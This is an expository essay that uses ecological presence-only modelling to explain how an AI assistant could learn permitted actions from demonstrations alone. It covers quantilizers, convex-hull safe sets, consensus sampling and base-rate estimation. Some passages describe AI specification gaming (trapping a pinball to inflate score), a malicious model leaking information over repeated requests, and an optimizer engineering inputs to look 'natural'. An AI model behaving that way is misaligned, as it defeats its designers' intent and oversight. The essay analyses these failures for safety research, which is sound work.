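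Ecologists had already been estimating the same quantity in other ways. *Maxent*, a popular program, fits the most even distribution over the region that has the same average for each variable as the sightings. If rainfall averages 900 millimetres at the sightings, it must also average 900 under the fitted distribution. Fithian and Hastie (2012), in *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data*, show that fitting a Poisson point process leads to the same condition. Given the same variables and background points, the two methods therefore produce the same map, except that the point process multiplies it by the number of sightings.

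Logistic regression agrees with them when the background sample is large enough. Warton and Shepherd proved that its slopes (the weights on temperature, rainfall and so on) converge to those of the point process as the number of evenly spread or random points grows. Only the intercept, which sets the overall level of the scores, keeps falling. *Conceptual and methodological advances in habitat‐selection modeling* describes using random points in a logistic regression as a legitimate computational trick for approximating a point process.

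With too few points, the approximation can be poor. Warton and Shepherd replaced their full grid of more than 86,000 points with 1,000 random ones, which was within the normal range for ecologists at the time. The coefficient for minimum temperature changed from −16.3 to −9.9, and the standard errors were 30% to 80% larger. They recommend adding points until the maximized likelihood stops changing, instead of basing the number of points on the number of sightings.

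Fithian and Hastie found a second source of error, which arises when the model has the wrong shape, as nearly every model does. A probability can't exceed 1, so once a logistic regression's fitted probability is close to 1, even large further increases in density hardly affect the fit. The slopes then depend on the ratio of sightings to background points. Fithian and Hastie solve this by giving every background point a very large weight, which pushes all the fitted probabilities close to zero. As the weight grows, the slopes converge to those of a point process model fitted to the same points. They suggest that the weight is large enough when the highest fitted probability is below about 0.001. A large weight doesn't make up for having too few background points, however. The equal weighting that Barbet-Massin and colleagues recommend doesn't give exactly the point-process slopes, even with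 more background points, because the background's total weight stays equal to that of the sightings. The difference should be small if the model has nearly the right shape.

For the shop, the 9,000 permitted commands in the background sample are no longer mistakes, because they aren't labeled as violations. They help measure what is available. If the log contains 200 card refunds and 20 store credits, and both kinds are equally common in the background, the model estimates that staff issue card refunds ten times as often as store credits, relative to availability. Generating ten times as many background commands won't change that ratio.

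The shop can't learn what is forbidden from the ratio, since refunds and store credits are both permitted. The developer still has to correct for uneven recording, for instance with the target-group background that Phillips and colleagues proposed, and decide which commands belong in the region $A$. VanDerWal and colleagues used Maxent, so their finding about the region's size applies even to modellers who never call their points absences.

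### Peng and Billard's two methods

In AI, Peng and Billard have tried both ways of treating the comparison cases, which they take from a policy trained to earn a high reward.

Peng and Billard treat these cases as a background sample. They train a classifier as though every state from the policy were forbidden, then lower the cut-off to correct for the mislabelled ones. If $f$ is the share of permitted cases in the training data that come from the demonstrations, the cut-off moves from $0.5$ to $0.5f$. In the shop's example, $f$ is 1,000 out of 10,000, or 0.1, so the cut-off becomes 0.05. Permitted actions score 0.1, which is above the cut-off, and forbidden ones score zero.

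This correction works only if the demonstrator and the policy visit the permitted states in the same proportions, which is a strong assumption for two agents with different restrictions. It also requires $f$. A common estimate of $f$ is the highest score that the classifier gives to any demonstrated state, which correctly gives 10% in the shop's example. This estimate works if the classifier is accurate and some states are almost certain to be permitted. Peng and Billard describe it, but in their experiments they set the cut-off by hand, at 0.2 for two tasks with a point robot and 0.3 for a simulated ant. In the point-robot tasks, their method located the forbidden region more accurately than Anwar and colleagues' method and led to fewer violations. In the ant task, where the rule was a single straight wall, the two methods performed about equally well.

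The other method, in *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, drops the assumption about proportions and selects pseudo-absences:

1. Train a policy to maximize reward under the constraint learned so far, and run it from the same starting points as the demonstrations.
2. Keep only the runs that earn at least as much as the matching demonstration, or more by some margin if the demonstrator may have been inefficient.
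3. For each state in those runs, calculate the average distance to the nearest one to three demonstrated states. Label the state as forbidden if this distance exceeds a threshold.
4. From each run, add the state that is closest to those already labelled as forbidden.
5. Train a classifier on the demonstrated states and the forbidden ones, including those saved from earlier rounds. Then repeat.

Peng and Billard tested this in simulation, using demonstrations from a program that knew the true rules. In one task, a robot arm had to reach a target without entering a region of tall cylinders. The method learned from ten demonstrations and identified 94% of the forbidden space, and the resulting policy broke the rule in only 0.5% of its steps. But only 48% of the space it marked as forbidden was actually forbidden. With a different type of controller, it found 99.9% of the forbidden space, but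 the share of marked space that was actually forbidden fell to 42%.

The low violation rate therefore hides many false prohibitions. A robot arm with room to spare can go around free space that was wrongly marked as forbidden, but a customer who is owed a split refund has no way around a rule that wrongly forbids it.

The method did better on a speed limit. From 30 demonstrations, it learned how fast the arm could move in each direction. The average overlap between the learned and true limits was 0.87, compared with 0.77 for Anwar and colleagues' method. Violations fell from 28% of steps to 3.5%. On the half-cheetah, whose state has 18 dimensions, the method had the highest overlap of the four tested and the second-lowest violation rate.

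### What the method inherits from ecology

Keeping only high-reward runs has no real equivalent in ecology. If the demonstrator is competent and the reward is correct, each of these runs contains at least one violation, whereas choosing a hillside at random gives no evidence that the species is absent there. The other steps closely resemble choices that ecologists make and have the same weaknesses.

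| Step | Ecological counterpart | Inherited error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking comparison cases from a reward-seeking policy | Limiting the region that points come from | The classifier has no examples from places the policy never goes |
| Selecting states far from the demonstrations | Environmental filtering | Permitted actions that nobody demonstrated count as violations |
| Training on the selected states | Logistic regression with pseudo-absences | The classifier treats guesses as facts, and saved mistakes stay in the training data |

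The distance threshold determines whether the learner tends to permit too much or forbid too much. A high threshold leaves a wide gap between the demonstrations and the nearest labelled violation, and the learned boundary may fall anywhere in it. This made Chefaoui and Lobo's maps overpredict the species' range, and in the shop it would cause false permissions. Peng and Billard recognise the problem when demonstrations run close to the true boundary, and they use step 4 to fill part of the gap. A low threshold labels too many permitted states as forbidden, which probably explains much of the excess around the cylinders. A threshold of zero forbids almost everything that nobody demonstrated.

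Peng and Billard acknowledge that the threshold is hard to choose and that the results depend on it quite strongly. For the half-cheetah, they guessed that about 80% of the states visited by an unconstrained policy were forbidden, and set the threshold to match. Setting this distance threshold therefore still requires a guess at the missing base rate.

The shop would also have to define distance. A refund to the wrong card can match a logged refund in amount, date and receipt and differ only in the card number, so most measures would place it very close to the demonstrations. Splitting a refund between the two cards used for the purchase is permitted, but it would look much further away because it requires two payments, which no logged case has. The method would then be likely to permit the refund to the wrong card and forbid the split one. The developer could fix this by giving a lot of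 weight to whether the refund goes to the card used for the purchase, but that requires already knowing the rule the assistant was supposed to learn.

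## Allowing only what resembles the demonstrations

Peng and Billard used distance from the demonstrations to pick stand-in violations, then trained a classifier on them. The shop could instead draw a boundary around the demonstrations and forbid everything outside it. This requires no negatives, background sample or knowledge of what staff want, but it assumes a shape for the boundary. The assistant will also refuse many harmless requests.

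### Climate envelopes

The first software package for species distribution modelling worked this way. Booth (2025), in *The Origins of Modern Species Distribution Modelling*, describes BIOCLIM, which became available in Australia in January 1984. The program takes the latitude, longitude and elevation of each sighting, estimates the monthly temperatures and rainfall there, and calculates variables such as mean annual temperature (12 variables at first, later 19). It then marks the places where the climate falls within the range found at the sightings. A 1986 map shows 124 sightings of De Vis' banded snake, surrounded by "core" locations and by "marginal" ones where it might also live.

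The method is still in use. A 2023 study applied it to 48,129 tree species, using more than 44 million records. But CSIRO's *BIOCLIM* (2018), a page from Australia's national science agency, says the method is now used mainly for teaching and for comparison with newer methods.

An envelope for the shop would record the smallest and largest refund in the log and the shortest and longest time since purchase, and allow any refund within both ranges. BCCVL's *Bioclim*, a guide from an Australian modelling platform, warns that this method is prone to overprediction. The guide also says that the method ignores interactions between variables, which is probably part of the reason. Suppose staff refund up to $480 in the first week after a purchase and up to $50 for the rest of the two months. The envelope would allow a $480 refund on day 60, because each number is within its own range.

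### How many examples the tightest box needs

If the permitted set is a box, false permissions are impossible. Suppose the shop permits exactly those refunds that fall between two amounts and between two dates. The learner draws the smallest rectangle that contains every logged refund. All the logged refunds lie inside the true rectangle, so the learned rectangle does too. The only possible errors are false prohibitions of refunds that fall inside the true rectangle but outside the learned one.

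A short argument shows how many examples make the gap small. Along the inside of each side of the true rectangle, mark a strip just wide enough to hold a share $\varepsilon/4$ of permitted refunds. If at least one logged refund lands in each strip, the whole gap lies within the four strips, and the learner refuses at most a share $\varepsilon$ of permitted refunds. The chance that $m$ independent refunds all miss a particular strip is $(1-\varepsilon/4)^m$, which is at most $e^{-\varepsilon m/4}$. The chance that they miss at least one of the four is therefore at most $4e^{-\varepsilon m/4}$. To keep this below $\delta$, the learner needs

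$$m \ge \frac{4}{\varepsilon}\ln\frac{4}{\delta}.$$

With 95% confidence, 351 examples are enough to keep the error at or below 5%. This bound holds only if the logged refunds come from the same distribution as the refunds the assistant will face, so a bound based on a day-shift log may not hold for the night shift.

Each additional feature adds two sides to the box. By the same argument, the shop's 1,000 actions are enough for four features but not quite for five, and BIOCLIM's 19 variables would require 5,042 examples. Fewer may be enough in practice, because the argument covers even the worst-case distribution. The refused 5% are customers seeking the largest or latest permitted refunds, because the gap runs along the edges of the box.

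### A hole in the permitted region

Suppose the shop permits refunds of up to $200 within 30 days. After a scam involving gift cards, it forbids refunds of $95 to $105 on days 10 to 14. The permitted region is now a rectangle with a hole in it. Logged refunds surround the hole, so the smallest rectangle that contains them also covers the hole, and the assistant permits the refunds the shop has forbidden. Collecting more examples makes it more certain that the rectangle will cover the hole.

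If the learner allows for holes, it learns almost nothing. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) describes a general version of the tightest fit called the *closure*, the set of cases permitted under every candidate rule that fits the examples. If the true rule is one of the candidates, the closure lies inside the permitted set. When the candidates are rectangles, the closure is the smallest rectangle containing the examples. When they include rectangles with a small hole anywhere, any refund missing from the log might be in the hole, so the closure shrinks to the logged refunds.

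Ben-David and colleagues also give the known condition for learning from positive examples under any distribution. Learning is possible if and only if the collection of all intersections of finitely many candidate sets has a finite *VC dimension*. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of cases that the collection can split in every possible way. Rectangles meet this condition because the intersection of two rectangles is another rectangle. Allowing holes in them violates it, because enough holes can remove any chosen cases.

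Learning from positive examples alone can fail even when the boundary is a single straight line. A shop might require the amount in dollars plus five times the number of days since purchase to stay below 300. The permitted set is then one side of a sloping line, and intersections of such sets can be polygons with any number of sides. *Smoothed Analysis of Learning from Positive Samples* (Lee, Mehrotra and Zampetakis, 2025) lists this case among the classic negative results, which it describes as ruling out almost every interesting class. It also shows that adding unlabelled cases from a reference distribution makes every class with a finite VC dimension learnable, provided that nothing common in real use is vanishingly rare in the reference. A background sample can therefore replace the assumption about shape, as long as the recorded features fully determine what is permitted.

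Some rules that a shop might write do pass. *Conservative classifiers do consistently well with improving agents* (2025) lists both rectangles and rules that join several either-or conditions with "and", such as "a receipt or the manager's approval, and the original card or store credit". The learner writes down every possible either-or condition of a fixed length, strikes out each one that some logged action breaks, and enforces the rest. If the true rule has this form, the learner never strikes out a real condition, so again there are no false permissions. But it will keep enforcing conditions that aren't in the true rule if nobody in the log had a reason to break them.

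### Mixing whole policies

Soft constraints, such as a weekly cap on goodwill credits, limit totals over time. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, therefore draw the boundary around policies instead of single actions. They describe each policy $\pi$ by its *discounted feature expectations*,

$$\mathbf{f}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\, \mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

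where $\mathbf{f}(s_t,a_t)$ is a list of numbers that describes one step, such as whether it issues a credit or waives the need for a receipt. The result is the expected total of each number over a whole run, with later steps counting for less. Each unknown rule sets a limit $\xi$ on some weighted sum of these totals, $\phi \cdot \mathbf{f}(\pi) \le \xi$.

Ignoring the discounting, suppose one clerk averages 2 credits and 10 waived receipts a week, and another averages 8 credits and 2 waived receipts. Both obey the rules. A policy halfway between them has 5 credits and 6 waived receipts, and under any rule of this form its weighted sum is the average of the two clerks' sums. Neither clerk is over the limit, so the average can't be either. For any $\lambda$ between 0 and 1,

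$$\phi \cdot \big(\lambda\, \mathbf{f}(\pi_1) + (1-\lambda)\, \mathbf{f}(\pi_2)\big) \le \lambda \xi + (1-\lambda)\xi = \xi.$$

The same holds for any number of demonstrators. The safe set is the *convex hull* of their feature expectations, meaning all their weighted averages, and the assistant picks the policy in it that earns the most reward on its own task. The developer doesn't need to know what the clerks wanted or assume that they worked efficiently.

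Lindner and colleagues prove that this is the largest set of policies that can be guaranteed safe. For every policy outside it, some combination of rules and rewards would make all the demonstrators' behaviour optimal but forbid that policy. A policy with only one credit and one waived receipt looks more cautious than either of the two clerks, but it is outside their hull and can't be guaranteed safe, because a rule could also set a minimum. If the demonstrators behave optimally and the new task comes from the same source as theirs, the chance of losing any reward by staying in the hull approaches zero as demonstrations accumulate. The number of demonstrations needed can grow very quickly with the number of features.

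The averaging applies to feature totals, and averaging actions could be disastrous. If one driver passes an obstacle on the left and another on the right, averaging their steering sends the car straight into it, while choosing between the two routes by coin toss is safe. If the features record which parts of the road a car crosses, no policy in the hull hits the obstacle, since neither driver did. But if the only feature is the car's average position across the road, hitting the obstacle gives the same feature value as the coin toss. The proof is still valid, but its assumption that the rule depends only on a weighted sum of the features no longer holds.

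In tests on small grids with limits on how often an agent could visit certain cells, the method stayed within the limits even when the goals changed, while alternatives that inferred a reward from the demonstrations exceeded the limits. In a simulated road junction, the method learned from left and right turns and then safely drove straight ahead. It needed about 200 demonstrations to reach high rewards. When the search for a policy inside the hull failed, the car fell back on a controller that stood still before the junction and earned no reward. Lindner and colleagues report that every policy they found inside the hull was safe, but some of the safety in their results comes from this fallback controller.

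### Limiting how much likelier an action can become

Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a softer boundary in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, the post about the burrito machine. The machine first learns a *natural distribution* $b$, which gives the probability $b(x)$ that an ordinary burrito has the exact arrangement of atoms $x$. The machine can't print every arrangement, so it has to use some other distribution $f$. Taylor measures the danger of the change in *bits of unnaturalness*,

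$$n = \max_x \log_2 \frac{f(x)}{b(x)}.$$

If no burrito is more than eight times as likely as it would naturally be, $f$ has at most three bits. In the simplest case, a machine samples from $b$ but keeps only printable burritos. If one natural burrito in eight is printable, each printable one becomes eight times as likely, which is three bits. If only one in a billion is printable, the change is about 30 bits, and the printable ones may be a very strange selection.

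The measure leads directly to a bound on harm. Let $c(x)$ be the cost of burrito $x$, which can be anything from zero upwards. Since $f(x)$ is never more than $2^n b(x)$,

$$\sum_x f(x)\,c(x) \;\le\; 2^n \sum_x b(x)\,c(x).$$

With three bits, the expected harm is at most eight times that of a natural burrito, and nobody has to specify the harms or identify the dangerous burritos. In the shop, if the average staff action causes 10 cents' worth of harm, an assistant with a three-bit allowance causes at most 80 cents' worth per action on average.

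Taylor raised several problems herself, including the risk of paralysis. If the shop replaces paper vouchers with electronic ones, every electronic voucher has a natural probability close to zero, and the assistant can't issue any. She saw no clear way to decide which departures from the natural distribution are safe.

Repetition is a bigger problem because the bits add up across actions. Suppose staff issue a goodwill credit in one action out of ten, and the assistant uses its three bits to issue one in eight out of ten. The chance that ten actions in a row are all credits rises from one in 10 billion to about 11%. If harm adds up across actions, the total is still at most eight times the natural level. But the bound becomes nearly worthless when the harm comes from the combination, as when ten small credits go to the same fraudster. Taylor's example is a dangerous message that someone could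 reconstruct from many burritos but not from one. She suggests also limiting how unnatural the process that chooses $f$ can be.

She adds a stranger worry about butterfly effects. Making one burrito could by chance change history for the worse, so even the natural distribution might carry a huge expected harm. An equally huge expected benefit normally offsets that harm, but one bit of selection is enough to discard the half of all burritos that would have changed history for the better.

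### Quantilizers

Taylor turned the same bound into a way of choosing good actions. A *quantilizer* takes a distribution of ordinary actions, ranks them by expected usefulness, and picks at random from the top fraction $q$. For a refund case, the assistant could generate 1,000 typical staff responses, rank them by how satisfied the customer would be, and choose one of the best 125 at random. Each of these becomes eight times as likely, so the assistant uses three bits. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that, in general, an action chosen from the top 10% does at most 10 times as much harm, on average, as an ordinary action, and one chosen from the top 1% at most 100 times as much. It also reports that ordinary quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the idea to sequences of decisions, but the corresponding result for repeated games assumes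 that the harms are independent, which ten credits to one fraudster would violate.

Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, tested quantilizers on three games in which a program could earn a high score without doing what the designer wanted. In a pinball game, for example, it could trap the ball between two bumpers indefinitely. In all three games, quantilizers did better by the designer's real standard than programs that maximized the score. But quantilizers clearly beat plain imitation of the human players only in a hopping-robot game, with the most selective setting, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball, because it requires a limit on how far the score can underrate an action.

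### Whether the learned distribution is safe to follow

These bounds are relative to $b$, and a learned $b$ only approximates the staff's behavior. Suppose staff would never export the customer list. A sample of 1,000 actions can't establish this, and the rule of succession, a standard estimate for events that haven't happened yet, puts the probability of an export at 1 in 1,002. With three bits, the assistant could raise that probability to 8 in 1,002, or about eight exports per thousand actions.

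*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) analyses the same gap for a related limit on the average log ratio instead of the maximum. Its remedy is a pessimistic imitator, which gives an action a substantial probability only if all the sufficiently plausible models of the demonstrator do. The principle is roughly "Don't do anything I might never do". In an extreme case the imitator gives every action a probability of zero, so the system needs a person it can ask for help.

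Another option is to use several models. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) assumes that at least $s$ of $k$ models are safe, without knowing which. Its algorithm draws an output from a random model and looks up the probability that each model gives it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the $s$ lowest values divided by the average of all $k$. After $R$ rejections, it gives no answer. Suppose $s = 2$ and one of three models often exports the list, while the other two never do. The two lowest values for an export are then zero, so the algorithm never accepts one.

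The risk of an unsafe output is at most $R$ times the average risk of the $s$ safest models, however "unsafe" is defined. This bound applies to a single request, and the information that a malicious model can leak accumulates over repeated requests. The algorithm also gives no answer when the safe models rarely produce the same outputs, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that the outputs of even harmless language models may overlap very little.

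If all the models learn from one biased log, agreement between them doesn't help. Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, illustrates this problem with an extreme counterexample to Taylor's measure. Suppose a distant gamma-ray burst raises the level of radioactive carbon-14 in the food chain while cooks are making the example burritos. All the examples are equally radioactive, so $b$ treats that level of radioactivity as a fixed property of burritos. Some examples also contain scraps of tinfoil, so $b$ allows varying amounts of metal.

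By the time the machine starts work, the radiation has faded, so a burrito made from ordinary ingredients has a natural probability of zero. But the machine could fill a burrito with nanomachines that filter out ordinary carbon-12 until its radioactivity matches that of the examples. This burrito has an unusual amount of metal but the right amount of carbon-14, so it scores as more natural than a harmless one. Adding nanomachines to the machine's options lowers the measured danger, because the feasible burritos then cover more of the natural distribution.

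Something similar could happen in the shop if it recorded its log during a sale, when every order had a discount code. After the sale, an honest refund on an order without a code looks unnatural. The log also contains a few corrections to orders, so adding an expired code and then refunding the order looks more natural than just refunding it.

This is an extreme form of sampling bias, because a circumstance of the recording has become a property of the permitted cases. In ecology, the same error produces a wrong map, like the one that showed the golden-crowned kinglet wherever people look for birds. A machine that chooses its actions to match the record can also recreate the circumstance. A comparison like the target-group background would have exposed the problem, because other food from the same months was just as radioactive, and orders that nobody refunded also had discount codes. A method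 that uses only the positives cannot make this comparison.

### What counts as similar

Every boundary in this family depends on the features that describe an action and on how the method compares them. *Trust The Typical* (Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for language models built from about 40,000 safe prompts and no harmful ones. The filter converts each text into lists of numbers that represent its meaning and flags texts unlike the safe ones. In a preliminary comparison of 10,000 safe and 2,000 toxic texts, the straight-line distance from the average safe text separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.733. A distance that also accounts for how much safe texts vary in each direction reached 0.944.

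The share of harmless prompts the filter blocked depended heavily on which harmful texts it had to catch. Ganguly and colleagues made one version strict enough to catch 95% of harmful texts, then measured how many safe prompts it flagged. It flagged 2% when the harmful texts were offensive social media posts and 88% when they came from XSTest, a set of prompts that resemble harmless ones in wording. The safe prompts came from the same collections of instructions in both cases, so the offensive posts may have stood out partly because of their style, much as distant pseudo-absences make a species model look accurate.

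A forbidden refund is probably more like the second kind, with an ordinary amount and date but the wrong card. If the shop's filter did as badly on such refunds as this one did on XSTest, it would have to send 88% of legitimate requests to the manager to catch 95% of the forbidden ones.

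## Setting a cut-off when the share of forbidden actions is unknown

Ganguly and colleagues could make their filter strict enough to catch 95% of harmful texts because they had harmful texts to test it on. The shop has no recorded violations, so it can't tune its refund assistant this way. If a classifier scores refunds with a receipt at 0.4 and refunds without one at 0.2, the developer learns that a receipt makes a refund more acceptable. But the correct cut-off could be below both scores, between them or above both. To set it, the developer needs to know what share of the available actions the shop forbids, which the log doesn't record.

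### Two shops with the same log

A case enters the log only if the rules permit it and someone then carries it out and records it. Bekker and Davis (2020), in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, survey methods that start from this fact. For a case with features $x$,

$$P(\text{recorded} \mid x) = P(\text{permitted} \mid x) \times P(\text{recorded} \mid \text{permitted}, x).$$

This follows from the definition of conditional probability, because every recorded case is a permitted one. If the last factor is the same number $c$ for all permitted cases, the chance of being recorded is $c$ times the chance of being permitted. Sorting cases by either chance then gives the same order, whatever $c$ is, so a ranking can be excellent even when the actual chance of being permitted is unknown.

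Suppose customers make 1,000 refund requests with a receipt and 1,000 without, and the log contains refunds for 400 of the first group and 200 of the second. Whether the rules permit a refund also depends on the condition of the goods, which the log doesn't record. This log could have come from a lenient shop where staff process half of the permitted refunds on a terminal outside the log, or from a strict shop where every permitted refund is logged.

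| | With a receipt | Without a receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that appear in the log as refunds | 40% | 20% |
| Lenient shop: permitted | 80% | 40% |
| Lenient shop: forbidden | 20% | 60% |
| Strict shop: permitted | 40% | 20% |
| Strict shop: forbidden | 60% | 80% |

If the assistant may issue a refund whenever the shop permits more than half of such requests, it should accept requests with a receipt at the lenient shop and refuse every request at the strict one.

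The log does limit the possible base rates. Since $c$ can't exceed 1, the shop permits at least 40% of the requests with a receipt and 20% of those without. It can't permit more than 100% of the requests with a receipt, so $c$ is at least 0.4, and the shop permits at most half of the requests without one. The base rate across all 2,000 requests is therefore between 30% and 75%. Refunds without a receipt fail the more-than-half test throughout that range, so the developer can reject them without knowing the base rate. All of this depends on $c$ being the same for both groups. If staff record only a fifth of the permitted refunds without a receipt, the shop might permit every request without one.

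The arithmetic changes slightly when the comparison cases are a separate background sample. Phillips and Elith (2011), in *Logistic Methods for Resource Selection Functions and Presence-Only Species Distribution Models*, give the conversion. If a classifier trained on $n_p$ positives and $n_b$ background cases gives a case the score $s$, and the base rate is $\pi$, then

$$P(\text{permitted} \mid x) = \pi \, \frac{n_b}{n_p} \, \frac{s}{1-s}.$$

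With 1,000 logged actions and 10,000 random commands, a score of 10% means a command is certain to be permitted if 90% of all commands are permitted, but has only a 50% chance of being permitted if 45% are.

### Ecology's dispute over the missing number

Ecologists have argued for years over whether presence-only data can supply the base rate by themselves. Lele and Keim (2006), in *Weighted Distributions and Estimation of Resource Selection Probability Functions*, argued that they usually can. Their subject was how animals choose habitat. If $p(x)$ is the probability that an animal uses a place with conditions $x$, then the conditions at the places it uses follow

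$$f_{\text{used}}(x) = \frac{p(x)\, f_{\text{available}}(x)}{P},$$

where $P$ is the average of $p$ over all available places. Doubling $p$ everywhere also doubles $P$, so the used places look exactly the same. But this ambiguity matters only if the doubled curve is also a candidate. A logistic curve is S-shaped and levels off at 1, while a doubled one would level off at 2, which no logistic curve does. A modeller who considers only logistic curves can therefore find a single best one and read absolute probabilities from it. In general, Lele and Keim require that no two candidate curves be proportional to each other.

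The levelling off provides much of the information. If the recorded share of refunds rises as the amount falls, then flattens out below $20, the method treats refunds below $20 as almost certainly permitted and scales its estimates for larger refunds to match.

Lele and Keim tested this on simulated landscapes, with data on the places an animal had used and 10,000 random available ones. The estimates were nearly unbiased and only somewhat more variable than those from complete records of used and unused places. They also fitted the model to GPS collar data from mountain goats in British Columbia, and a logistic curve fitted better than an exponential one.

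They concede two exceptions. One is the exponential curve, $e^{\beta_0 + \beta_1 x}$, because multiplying it by a constant gives another exponential curve with a different $\beta_0$. The other is when all the variables are categorical. The only variable in the example of the two shops is whether there is a receipt, which is categorical, so even Lele and Keim's method couldn't tell the shops apart. J. Andrew Royle and colleagues made a similar case in 2012 for estimating the probability that a species occupies a site.

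Ward and colleagues argued in 2009 that the base rate has to come from outside the data. As Phillips and Elith recount, presence-only data identify it only if the log odds of presence are exactly linear in the measured variables, an assumption strongly discouraged by Ward and colleagues. Their method takes the base rate as an input, then alternates between estimating which background sites the species occupies and refitting the model to those estimates.

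Trevor Hastie and William Fithian replied to Royle and colleagues in 2013 that such an estimate of the overall level depends on an unjustified assumption about the curve. In their work on point processes, they also point out that a probability of occurrence means nothing without a plot size, because a square 2 kilometres wide is more likely to contain a given bird than a square 1 kilometre wide. Presence-only records have no plot size, and a method that ignores plot size would have to predict the same probability for both squares. The shop's base rate similarly depends on the background sample. If the developer's program generates another 1,000 absurd refunds, the share of forbidden actions goes up although no rule has changed.

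Phillips and Elith tested the competing methods on simulated species. For one species, the true probability of presence was exactly eight times a logistic curve. It rose from about 14% to 95% over the simulated range of conditions, which is a reasonable response to a variable such as rainfall. The logistic curve has the same shape at one-eighth of the height. With unlimited data, a method that assumes a logistic curve would fit the lower curve and give an estimate that the species occupies about 5% of sites, when it really occupies about 44%. With 1,000 presences and 10,000 background points, the estimates varied widely from one simulation to the next, although the relative values were still about right.

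Another comparison used four species, each with 200 presences and 600 background points. The table gives the typical (root-mean-square) error in the estimated probability of presence, where 0.1 means 10 percentage points. The first three results columns are for Phillips and Elith's method, which needs a base rate.

| True curve | Correct base rate | Base rate 10% too high | Base rate 10% too low | Lele and Keim's method, no base rate |
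|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 0.048 | 0.075 | 0.066 | 0.234 |
| Logistic, from near 0 to near 1 | 0.047 | 0.071 | 0.066 | 0.165 |
| Eight times a logistic curve | 0.064 | 0.077 | 0.080 | 0.343 |
| Logistic, never above 12% | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.008 | 0.185 |

Using a slightly wrong base rate caused far less error than using none. The second and fourth rows are the strongest evidence against Lele and Keim's method, because the curve there really is logistic and the method still missed by 17 to 19 percentage points. In the fourth row, the probabilities stay so low that a logistic curve is hard to distinguish from an exponential one. The method did better in another of Phillips and Elith's experiments, which also used a true logistic curve but covered a wider range of conditions. Its estimates there were approximately unbiased, though they varied more than Phillips and Elith's.

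The argument later spread to estimating how many animals observers miss when they visit each site only once. Solymos and Lele (2015), in *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods*, accept a critic's proof that some detection models leave the answer undetermined and bias the population estimates. They also note that this problem closely resembles estimating habitat use. Their defence therefore depends on which curves a modeller may assume.

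By then it was settled that presence-only data can give relative values if the recording is fair, but that the absolute level has to come from outside information or an assumed curve. The same data cannot confirm the assumed level, because a logistic curve and the same curve at half the height fit equally well. Trusting the curve is therefore a matter of judgement, and a shop has good reason not to trust it. If the shop forbids half of even the smallest refunds because the goods are damaged, and the log has no column for damage, the share of refunds allowed will level off at 50% and the method will treat this as 100%.

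### Do demonstrations meet the usual assumptions?

Positive-unlabeled learning has its own methods for estimating the base rate. Bekker and Davis describe the assumptions behind these methods. Some of those assumptions fit a log of demonstrations much better than others.

**Random labelling** means that every permitted case has the same chance of being recorded. Demonstrations rarely satisfy this, because staff choose actions that help customers. They look up orders all day but may never have had a reason to split a refund between two cards. Random labelling also doesn't determine the base rate by itself, since both shops in the example satisfy it.

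Bekker and Davis describe a weaker assumption, that permitted cases are less likely to be recorded the more they resemble forbidden ones. This seems plausible when clerks pass borderline refunds to the manager. Cases are still ranked correctly, but a developer who uses one average value of $c$ will underestimate how often borderline refunds are permitted and set too strict a cut-off for them.

**Separable classes** means that the recorded features perfectly distinguish permitted cases from forbidden ones. Rules fit this assumption better than species do, because a $200 limit is exact. If the assumption held, every kind of refund that appears in the log would be permitted without exception. If labelling were also random, every kind in the log would appear at the same rate. The rates of 40% and 20% contradict this, so at least one of the two assumptions is false at any shop with this log. The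 developer can run this check without examples of violations, but it won't reveal whether staff record the two kinds unevenly or the log lacks a column that the rules depend on.

**A purely positive region** is a group of cases that are all permitted, even if permitted and forbidden cases overlap elsewhere. The share of this group that appears in the log equals $c$. The shop is much better off than an ecologist because its owner can name such a group, such as refunds under $20 to the original card within a week. If half of these requests appear in the log, $c$ is 0.5 and the shop is the lenient one. Applying this $c$ to other refunds still assumes random labelling. If staff record easy refunds more reliably than difficult ones, the assistant will forbid too many of the difficult ones.

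If there is no owner to ask, the developer can instead use the estimate that Peng and Billard describe, which takes the highest recorded share as $c$. In the example, this gives 0.4, so the developer would conclude that the shop permits all requests with a receipt and half of those without, which is more permissive than either of the two shops.

The same bias arises beyond this example. The proof by Sang and colleagues that such data can't determine the base rate also shows that if one base rate fits, every lower one fits too. The weakest of the standard assumptions, *irreducibility*, selects the highest base rate that fits. *Mixture Proportion Estimation and Weakly-supervised Kernel Test for Conditional Independence* (2026) explains that irreducibility requires that the distribution of negatives not be a mixture that contains the distribution of positives. This assumption fails whenever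 the shop forbids some refunds for reasons that don't appear in the log. Estimators that rely on it will then make the assistant too permissive, which is the worse error if a forbidden action does more harm than a refusal.

The same 2026 paper gives alternative conditions that identify the base rate, and Sang and colleagues give another. Sang and colleagues let each feature's effect follow a curve of any shape, but require these effects to add up on a logarithmic scale. One feature isn't enough, because changing its curve can compensate for any change in the base rate. If at least two features matter, counting some permitted-looking cases as forbidden would make the effects stop adding up, so only one base rate fits.

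In simulations with a true base rate of 40% and curved effects, their estimates from 7,500 cases were off by less than 1 percentage point on average. A model with straight-line effects was off by about 5 points in one setting and 9 in the other. With a smaller sample of 1,250 labelled positives and 250 unlabelled cases, the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 73% of the time in one setting and 61% in the other.

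For a Swiss tree species with 5,528 records, the flexible model estimated that 12.4% of the background sites were occupied (interval 10.6% to 14.2%), while the straight-line model estimated 14.6%. The true share is unknown, but the choice of curve can change the estimate by more than the reported uncertainty.

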